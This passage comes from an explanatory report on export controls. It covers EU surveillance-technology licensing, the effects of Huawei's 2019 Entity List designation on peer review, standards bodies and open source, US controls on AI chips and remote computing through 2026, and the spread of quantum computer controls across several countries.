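European governments had been applying the control since late 2014, and Hacking Team was an early test of it. In 2015 Italy gave the company a global licence, which let it sell to a long list of countries without applying for each sale. That July a hacker published the company's internal files, which showed that its customers had included the security services of Ethiopia and Sudan. Italy revoked the global licence in the spring of 2016, and Hacking Team then needed approval for each sale outside the EU. The licence requirement let Italian officials stop exports, but they restricted the company's sales only after an illegal hack had exposed its customers.

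The EU rewrote its dual-use regulation in 2021, partly because of such sales. It now requires a licence for some surveillance products that are not on the control list, if they may be used for repression or serious human rights violations. Governments must consider the destination's human rights record when deciding on a licence, and the European Commission must publish yearly figures. Markéta Gregorová, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, said that authoritarian regimes would "no longer be able to secretly get their hands on European cyber-surveillance", as Security Affairs reported.

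EU governments have since refused few applications to export surveillance items. In 2024 they received 320, covering 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Only 18 were for intrusion software, while 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4% of the decisions. In 2023 they had issued 330 and refused 20, or just under 6%.

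A low refusal rate could mean that governments approve almost anything, or that companies do not apply when they expect a refusal. The published data are not enough to tell which, because the Commission reports product types and destinations separately. It lists 18 applications for intrusion software, but not the buyers' countries.

Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests about surveillance exports to all 27 EU member states. Many answers were incomplete, with officials citing trade secrets or national security. The replies still revealed exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Human Rights Watch concluded that member states routinely export to countries with well-documented histories of abuse. It blames the Commission's January 2024 reporting guidelines for much of the secrecy, and criticizes the regulation for requiring governments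 only to "consider" human rights. A spokesperson replied that the Commission "attaches great importance to the issue of cyber-surveillance items", according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*.

### Campaigners and researchers

Human rights groups had wanted the control and welcomed it. New America's *Stopping the Unlawful Trade of Surveillance Tech* (2014) called the two entries "historic steps", and Omanovic stressed that governments had for the first time recognised a need to license the spying tools used by police and intelligence agencies. Human Rights Watch still regards the 2013 decision as an important first step, though one with limited power to restrict sales. Ruiu, however, said the control stopped "the good guys" and did nothing to "the bad guys".

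The first half of Ruiu's complaint was largely right about the technology entry, as Wassenaar members acknowledged in the 2017 amendments. It is a weaker argument against controlling the consoles that spyware companies sell, because few researchers need to export those. The second half is harder to answer. A licence requirement stops a sale only if officials are willing to refuse the licence, and governments often have their own reasons to approve. Israel follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware that customers used against journalists and activists in many countries. In November 2021 the United States put Pegasus's maker, NSO Group, on the Entity List. This restricted what NSO could buy from American suppliers, but Israeli officials still decided whether it could export its spyware.

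## Huawei's 2019 listing and its effect on peer review, standards and open source

In 2019, two years before it listed NSO Group, the United States put Huawei on the Entity List to restrict what the company could buy. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, was the world's biggest maker of telecommunications equipment and second-biggest maker of smartphones. Within two weeks the listing had also disrupted academic peer review, and it later kept American engineers quiet in meetings on technical standards.

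### What the listing covered

BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 16 May and named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. It cited an indictment that accused Huawei of illegally supplying Iran with goods, technology and banking services from the United States. Anyone sending the listed companies an item subject to the EAR now needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covered advanced chips and also EAR99 items, such as coffee mugs and routine unpublished technical notes.

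The listing did not freeze Huawei's money, forbid Americans to buy from it, or restrict published information. Google, for example, stopped supplying its own apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could keep using the open-source core of Android. The rules were less clear about what Americans could say to Huawei's engineers in private, and about whether an email to one of them counted as an export to the company.

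### The IEEE peer-review episode

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which is incorporated in New York, publishes about 200 journals and other titles. It had some 422,000 members in 2019, more than half of them outside the United States. In 2003 the Treasury Department told the IEEE that editing papers from Iran required a sanctions licence, but the department reversed that position in April 2004.

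On 22 May, six days after the listing, IEEE (2019) issued guidance for its staff and volunteers. People employed or sponsored by Huawei could still be members, attend open conferences and submit papers. They could not act as reviewers, because they were not allowed to see other people's manuscripts before acceptance. The guidance allowed "substantive technical comments" on Huawei authors' own papers only after acceptance, when such comments are of little use. It also barred orders for IEEE hats and mugs shipped from the United States.

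The listing's effect on peer review drew little notice until 28 May 2019, when IEEE warned its journal editors of "severe legal implications" if they kept using Huawei reviewers, as KrASIA's *IEEE ignites backlash after barring Huawei-related scientists from peer review* reports. Huawei scientists could stay on editorial boards but "cannot handle any papers", according to the memo quoted by Asia Times.

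The decision leaked on Chinese social media on Wednesday. Zhang Haixia, a nanotechnology researcher at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE boards. On Thursday the China Computer Federation suspended its ties with IEEE's Communications Society. The federation urged its more than 50,000 members not to submit papers to the society or review for it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest*. Sixth Tone (2019) reported that by Friday IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, was criticising the restriction in a Chinese newspaper.

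The Commerce Department answered IEEE's request for clarification that same Friday, 31 May. On Sunday IEEE replaced its guidance and let Huawei employees edit and review again. Zhang said on Monday that she would rejoin, and called it a moment the academic community "should be proud of" (Wang, 2019, *Tech group eases stance on Huawei as Beijing lashes back*).

IEEE reversed its position on the legal ground that export controls did not apply to its publishing, the South China Morning Post reported. The exemption for published information already covered manuscripts sent to foreign reviewers, and the Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR. The new guidance also distinguished Huawei from its employees, so that an employee could now order a mug, for example, if IEEE shipped it to her home.

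IEEE's president, José Moura, later wrote in The Institute's *IEEE President's Column* that the restriction had affected "a small number of Huawei employees" and that IEEE had never imposed a total ban. He was right that there was no total ban, but he called peer review the "only exception" to normal participation, when the May guidance had also kept Huawei employees out of non-public technical discussions.

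### American engineers in standards meetings

Standards bodies had a harder legal problem than journals. A technical standard sets out, for example, how a phone and a mast exchange signals, so that equipment from different makers works together. Engineers from rival companies negotiate it over months, often in closed meetings and mailing lists. Many drafts are never published, and some bodies sell the finished standard or restrict access to it.

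BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019), issued days after the listing, allowed dealings with Huawei "as necessary for the development of 5G standards" in recognised international bodies. But because it mentioned only 5G, it suggested that work on other standards might be illegal. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the Bluetooth SIG and the SD Association, which maintain wireless and memory-card standards, suspended Huawei's membership and restored it within days. In June more than two dozen American standards groups told the Commerce Department that the listing had created "a serious problem of uncertainty", according to RCR Wireless News.

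In August 2019 BIS withdrew the 5G permission. ANSI (2019), which coordinates American standards bodies, told its members that BIS had done so on the ground that existing rules "suffice". BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019), issued at the same time, stated that when a listed company was involved, Americans needed a licence to share controlled, unpublished technology in a closed working group, by email within a standards body or in a private presentation. BIS was more lenient about drafts whose contents were going to be published, but it did not say whether this applied to closed meetings about those drafts.

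American engineers sat "back in silence" while Huawei gained a stronger voice, according to a Reuters report relayed in TelecomLead's *US drafts rule to allow Huawei and US firms to work*. Some companies stayed away. In April 2020 six Republican senators, including Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, asked the government for a rule confirming that Americans could take part in standards work. In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2020), they warned that Huawei was "well positioned to fill any gaps" the Americans left. The senators were not supporters of Huawei, and they objected that a measure against the company was giving it more influence over 5G.

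BIS then spent four years widening the permission.

| Rule | Who could receive the information | What Americans could share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology, to help write a standard in a "standards organization" |
| September 2022 | Companies on the Entity List, unless another end-use or end-user rule also applied | Low-level technology and software, plus some encryption, if the standard was to be published |
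| July 2024 | Anyone, as far as the EAR are concerned | The same items, for writing or applying a published standard or one meant for publication |

"Low-level" here means EAR99 items and those that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest control on its list. BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) withdrew the advisory opinion but applied only to Huawei, so American engineers still had to worry about any other listed company at the same meeting. BIS's *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) resolved that problem but left other restrictions in place, such as those on military users. By then, BIS had begun to rely on these restrictions much more. It listed over 400 organisations under such provisions between June 2020 and July 2024.

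BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) took a simpler approach and put the permitted exchanges outside the EAR. It also covered testing products against a finished standard, and standards that governments make compulsory, such as those for aircraft safety. In October 2024 BIS added some spacecraft software and technology to what could be exchanged. As of June 2025, *Patents and standards-related activity* still does not cover more tightly controlled technology or standards that a body intends to keep private.

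BIS concluded in 2024 that the danger of losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology with listed companies. It is unclear how much influence American companies lost. Most of the evidence comes from companies and trade associations that wanted looser rules, and BIS did not count the meetings American companies missed or the proposals that failed as a result.

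### Over-compliance

IEEE's editors and the standards engineers had similar reasons for caution. The 2018 export control statute allows a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. BIS can impose the civil penalty even for an unintentional violation. The harm from leaving someone out is usually much smaller and falls mainly on that person.

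Suppose a journal's lawyer puts the chance that sending a manuscript to a Huawei reviewer will lead to a $300,000 penalty at 1 in 200. The expected cost is $1,500, while finding another reviewer might take the editor an hour. Excluding the Huawei reviewer is the sensible choice for the journal, even though the lawyer is almost sure that the review is legal. If every journal reasons this way, Huawei's researchers lose access that they are still legally allowed to have.

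Commenters on BIS's 2022 rule described the same behaviour in standards work. One expected its legal department to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present. Another said that Americans had to "over screen" the other participants and keep rechecking them, because BIS might add someone to a list at any time. Smaller organisations, which had fewer people to do the checks, found this hardest.

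The Chinese boycott meant that excluding a handful of reviewers threatened IEEE's relations with tens of thousands of Chinese computer scientists, and IEEE could rely on an exemption once the government confirmed it. American companies that kept quiet in standards meetings faced no comparable boycott. Their caution also had a firmer legal basis. BIS had stated in an opinion that some of those exchanges needed a licence, so not all of the caution was over-compliance.

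### Open-source software and financial sanctions

Open-source projects avoid most of the standards bodies' problems by working in public. Their source code generally counts as published, so a Huawei engineer can read it and submit improvements. American reviewers can reply on a public mailing list without the reply counting as an export.

The best-known restrictions on open-source developers came mainly from financial sanctions, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Export controls apply to items, whereas sanctions can forbid almost any dealing with a person, company or territory, including providing a service. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions since 1988, but OFAC does not extend the exemption to works that are still being created. A sanctioned company may therefore be free to download a program even when an American cannot help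 it write the next version without risking a sanctions violation.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. Users there kept access to public projects but lost private storage and paid services. Some said they had received no warning and could not retrieve their private code. GitHub based the restrictions on users' apparent location rather than their nationality. In January 2021 it announced that OFAC had granted it a licence to offer its full service in Iran, after about two years of discussions that few smaller companies could have sustained.

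The RISC-V Foundation moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, before any rule had restricted it. RISC-V is an open instruction set (the commands a processor understands), and companies can design chips around it without paying for a licence. Huawei and Alibaba were among the foundation's members. In November 2019 the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were incorporated outside the United States.

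The RISC-V foundation's move to Switzerland changed little in export law. The published specification was already exempt from the EAR in the United States, and unpublished American technology stays under the EAR in Switzerland. The move may have protected the foundation from a future order aimed at American organisations, but it did not protect the foundation's American members. In 2023 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed requiring Americans to get a licence to work with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. That requirement would apply to them wherever the foundation was based.

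In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Maintainers decide which changes to accept in their part of the kernel. Kroah-Hartman gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the removals and dismissed many of the complaints as the work of Russian trolls.

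Several days later another developer, James Bottomley, explained the legal advice. People could not be maintainers if their employer was on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans generally may not do business, or was owned or controlled by a company on that list. This rule was much narrower than the ban on Russians that many developers had taken it for. Huawei was on the Entity List but not the SDN list, and its engineers kept contributing to the kernel. The removed developers could still download the code but no longer had a say in what went into it.

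### The NeurIPS policy of 2026

In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, confused these lists. It announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions, and its handbook linked to a government search tool to identify them. The tool covered far more than the restrictions NeurIPS had to follow. One Treasury list in the tool, for example, includes Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but only restricts Americans from investing in the companies on it.

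Two Tencent researchers declined senior roles at NeurIPS, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

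The organisers backed down on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said there was "never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". It corrected the link and said its policy now matched those of IEEE and other conferences. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the remaining restriction applies to those on a narrower sanctions list, which is aimed at targets such as terrorists and drug traffickers.

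The correction came four days after the dispute began, sooner than IEEE's had, but it did not satisfy CAST. The association still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. Chinese researchers can submit to the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, but they now have less reason to do so.

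## American controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The Huawei listing restricted one company and its affiliates. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send anyone in China the chips that train and run the largest AI models, and officials would refuse most applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mainly military reasons, such as China's potential use of the chips to model nuclear explosions and design missiles, but also cites mass surveillance.

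In August 2022, BIS had already told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia is the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. The October rule set out a public test that any company could apply to its own chips. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of them.

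### How the rules identify a controlled chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. AI chips typically run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is about the same whichever speed the maker advertises. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

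BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, turned this score into an exact formula for "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Makers often advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but exporters must use the ordinary figure.

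The 2023 rule also introduced a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die area is in square millimetres and includes only logic circuits with modern, non-planar transistors. Since November 2023 a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

BIS put somewhat weaker data-centre chips in a separate group, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The 2023 rule let companies send these chips to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS and officials did not object within 25 days. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was over that limit, so the company made a slower version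 for China.

Nvidia's specifications give these results for four data-centre chips:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
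| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

For the A100, 312 × 16 is 4,992, and dividing that by the chip's area of 826 square millimetres gives 6.04. The chip only just met the 2022 conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It also made the H800, a similar version of the H100. Slower links hinder training one model on thousands of chips, because the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can organise the work to reduce the amount of data exchanged.

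In 2023 BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability and dropped the link-speed condition. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new density threshold to capture the A800 and H800. But once link speed no longer counted, the A800's TPP alone was enough to bring it under the controls.

The density threshold matters more for smaller chips. A company with a design that has a TPP of 9,600 on 800 square millimetres of silicon could sell it as five chips of 160 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,920, and let the buyer wire them together. Each chip would still have a density of 12, so it would need a licence. To avoid both groups of controls, the company would have to enlarge each chip to more than 600 square millimetres without raising its TPP, which would make the chips very expensive for their computing power.

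### Design software, know-how and American engineers

The rules also cover the software and knowledge needed to design and make chips. Most designers of advanced chips rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. In August 2022 BIS began to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new type that makes chips faster and more efficient. The October rule added the software and technology for developing or producing the listed AI chips.

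This control can apply to a Chinese company's own designs. A Chinese company that uses certain American software to design a controlled chip needs an American licence to send the design from China to a factory abroad. BIS advised factories to check that the company had this licence, because they could break American law themselves by working from an unlicensed design.

A December 2024 rule extended the restrictions to other design software if the seller knows that the customer will use it for advanced chips to be made in China. BIS imposed a much broader requirement on 23 May 2025, when it sent Cadence an is-informed letter requiring a licence for ordinary chip-design software whenever a party to the transaction was in China. Synopsys and Siemens received similar letters, and Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July as part of a trade deal in which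 China eased its own restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The software was as useful for designing military chips in July as in May, so the letters seem to have been at least partly a bargaining tool.

The October 2022 rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence to "support" the production of advanced chips in China, even if they were supplying or servicing foreign equipment not covered by the EAR. BIS argued that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military industry made it hard for an engineer to tell where a chip would end up. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American equipment makers called engineers back from Chinese plants.

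In 2023 BIS specified that the restriction applied to people who authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the equipment. It exempted clerical work, as well as information that counts as published or as fundamental research. An American engineer may therefore publish a paper on a manufacturing process even if the restriction bars her from helping a Chinese plant run it. BIS also kept its 2022 exemption for deemed exports of chip technology.

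### The H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold and about 15% of the H100's. But BIS's formula ignored memory, and the H20's memory can deliver 4 terabytes of data per second, more than the standard H100's 3.35. Memory speed is especially important for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each piece of text it produces.

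In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, and other chips with similar memory or link speeds, now needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials said they would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would get 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, saying it might contain hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied.

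In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits include the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

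Under the new policy, published in the Federal Register (2026), a seller may send China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States. A third-party laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and the administration could collect its 25% there as an import tariff. The buyer has to prevent unauthorised remote use, and BIS requires a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

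Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had approval to sell small quantities of H200s to China but had no revenue from them yet, and that it did not know whether China would allow the imports. Such sales still needed a licence in November, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Why renting a chip was legal

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent one abroad. A company in Shanghai, for example, could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send data and instructions over the internet, and receive the results, which might include a fully trained model. The chips would stay in Malaysia and the company would learn nothing about how to make them, so no part of the arrangement would fit the ordinary definition of an export.

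BIS held in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

By October 2023 BIS knew this was undermining the chip controls. Its rule that month cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using advanced chips in data centres outside China. The rule required a licence to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company could no longer buy H100s for its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean owner.

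BIS also asked cloud companies how they would recognise a customer who was developing a dangerous AI model. It suggested a technical solution in which up to 256 chips could work together at full speed but exchange data only slowly with anything outside the group. This would allow small and medium training runs but make the largest ones impractical.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

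BIS restricted rentals in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an export rule. A recent executive order uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

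The rule controls the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. It requires a licence to send them abroad if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China. The restriction depends on where the customer is based, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centres in those countries, so sending chips to a data centre in Frankfurt could require a licence if it supplies significant computing power to Alibaba.

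The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. Under the EAR, a change in how an item is used within a foreign country can count as a transfer that needs a licence. A Malaysian company that bought H100s to serve local banks may therefore need a licence before renting them to a Chinese AI developer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company had no part in the original export.

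"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources and operate as a unified whole. Renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators would seem to avoid the limit, though training one model across them would be difficult.

Developers can still do substantial work within the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 757 H800s could complete in about five months. But leading models in 2026 need far more computing power, and developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

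BIS decides on licences case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products that online shops display or the videos that social media users see next, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, but it may be hard to enforce, since a customer can also use the same chips to train a language model.

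The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely, even if they are for a data centre with no Chinese customers. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided the exporter reports the transactions. Microsoft, for example, could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. Microsoft would still face the separate limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

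Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from an arms-embargoed country. The factories' duties build on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which followed reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made parts for Huawei's AI chips under an order from another company. Factories must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless, for example, an approved company designed it or a trusted packaging firm confirms that it has few enough transistors. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement for advanced chips.

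The parts of the rule have different deadlines:

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new exports and changes of use, and the changes for chip factories | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way | 19 December 2026 |
| Public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Licences for data centres that already supplied significant computing power to the restricted companies | 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect |

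Data centres that miss the February deadline but keep serving these customers could face restrictions on future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters greatly for operators who relied on the 2009 opinion. BIS used the same rule to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

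BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. The rule may still not cover American data centres, since it refers to overseas ones and supplying chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. Chinese companies can apparently still rent computing power inside the United States.

### Allied controls on chip-making equipment

Restrictions on chips would be less effective if China could easily make its own, and most of the advanced equipment for making them comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which manufacturers use for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands also began requiring licences to export some less advanced equipment.

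In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened American equipment controls and extended them to more foreign-made machines, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Chinese factories had meanwhile bought large amounts of equipment that was still legal, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Worried about stockpiling from the start, BIS had put the 2022 rule into effect immediately, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment.

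### Whether the controls have slowed China

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to Epoch, China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, but Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that it had never been short of money.

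Chinese models are nevertheless close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used benchmark scores to compare them in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The lag may be longer for some skills. In October, Epoch estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

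The three-month lag does not show that the controls have failed. Chinese developers have used chips that were legal when they bought them, such as the H800, and have rented others abroad. They can also learn from published research and from American models' outputs. Raschka compared only public models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. More computing power also lets a company run more experiments and serve more users, which benchmark scores do not measure. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly.

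Smuggling has also weakened the controls, though estimates of its scale vary widely. A 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China.

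The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips, may be larger. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips to China* (2026) describes charges against a Chinese electronics executive for conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. The charges remain allegations. Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faces questions in Congress about export controls.

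Critics argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. According to the news site TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

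American policy is only partly responsible for this shift. The Chinese government was promoting domestic chips long before 2022, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. But private companies had little reason to choose Huawei's chips while they could freely buy better ones from Nvidia. How far Huawei can now replace Nvidia depends largely on how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make without the best foreign equipment.

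## Quantum computer controls copied from country to country

Between May 2023 and October 2024, at least eleven governments put almost the same paragraphs controlling quantum computer exports into their own laws. They acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any member can block a change. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which summarises a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, says that Russia obstructed updates to the Wassenaar lists after 2022. By contrast, the United States wrote the AI chip controls first and then pressed its allies to follow.

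A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A machine that controls many qubits together could do certain tasks, such as breaking the encryption that protects most internet traffic, in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. No machine was close to breaking this encryption when the controls began. Nguyen (2025), in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing*, cites an estimate that breaking state-of-the-art encryption in eight hours would take 20 million qubits. The largest processor at the end of 2023, IBM's Condor, had 1,121 qubits.

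### Eleven national laws

Nguyen's legal citations give these dates:

| Country | Date | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26 May 2023 | Order ICT/534/2023 |
| France | 2 February 2024 | Order ECOI2401482A |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024 |
| Denmark | 11 June 2024 | Act No. 641, amending the Export Control Act |
| Canada | June 2024 | Order SOR/2024-112, amending the Export Control List |
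| Italy | 1 July 2024 | Decree setting up a national control list |
| Germany | 22 July 2024 | Amendment to the Foreign Trade Ordinance |
| Finland | 16 August 2024 | Act 500/2024 on dual-use exports |
| United States | 6 September 2024 | BIS interim final rule |
| Norway | 3 October 2024 | Amendment to the Export Control Regulations |
| Netherlands | 11 October 2024 | Ministerial regulation BZ2405833 |

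South Korea had adopted similar restrictions in February 2023, and Japan did so in 2024. The seven EU countries in the table relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control items not on the common list.

The wording is too similar for the governments to have drafted it separately. A French embassy spokesperson said the controls came from several years of multilateral negotiations, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*. Most likely, experts drafted the entry for Wassenaar, and governments adopted it at home when it could not pass there. Wassenaar's confidentiality prevents outsiders from confirming this.

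### The threshold

A quantum computer needs a licence if it has enough qubits and a low enough error rate. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) defines the terms:

- A *physical qubit* is a single two-level quantum system, such as one trapped ion, with no error correction. Engineers can combine many of these into one more reliable "logical" qubit, but the rule counts the physical ones.
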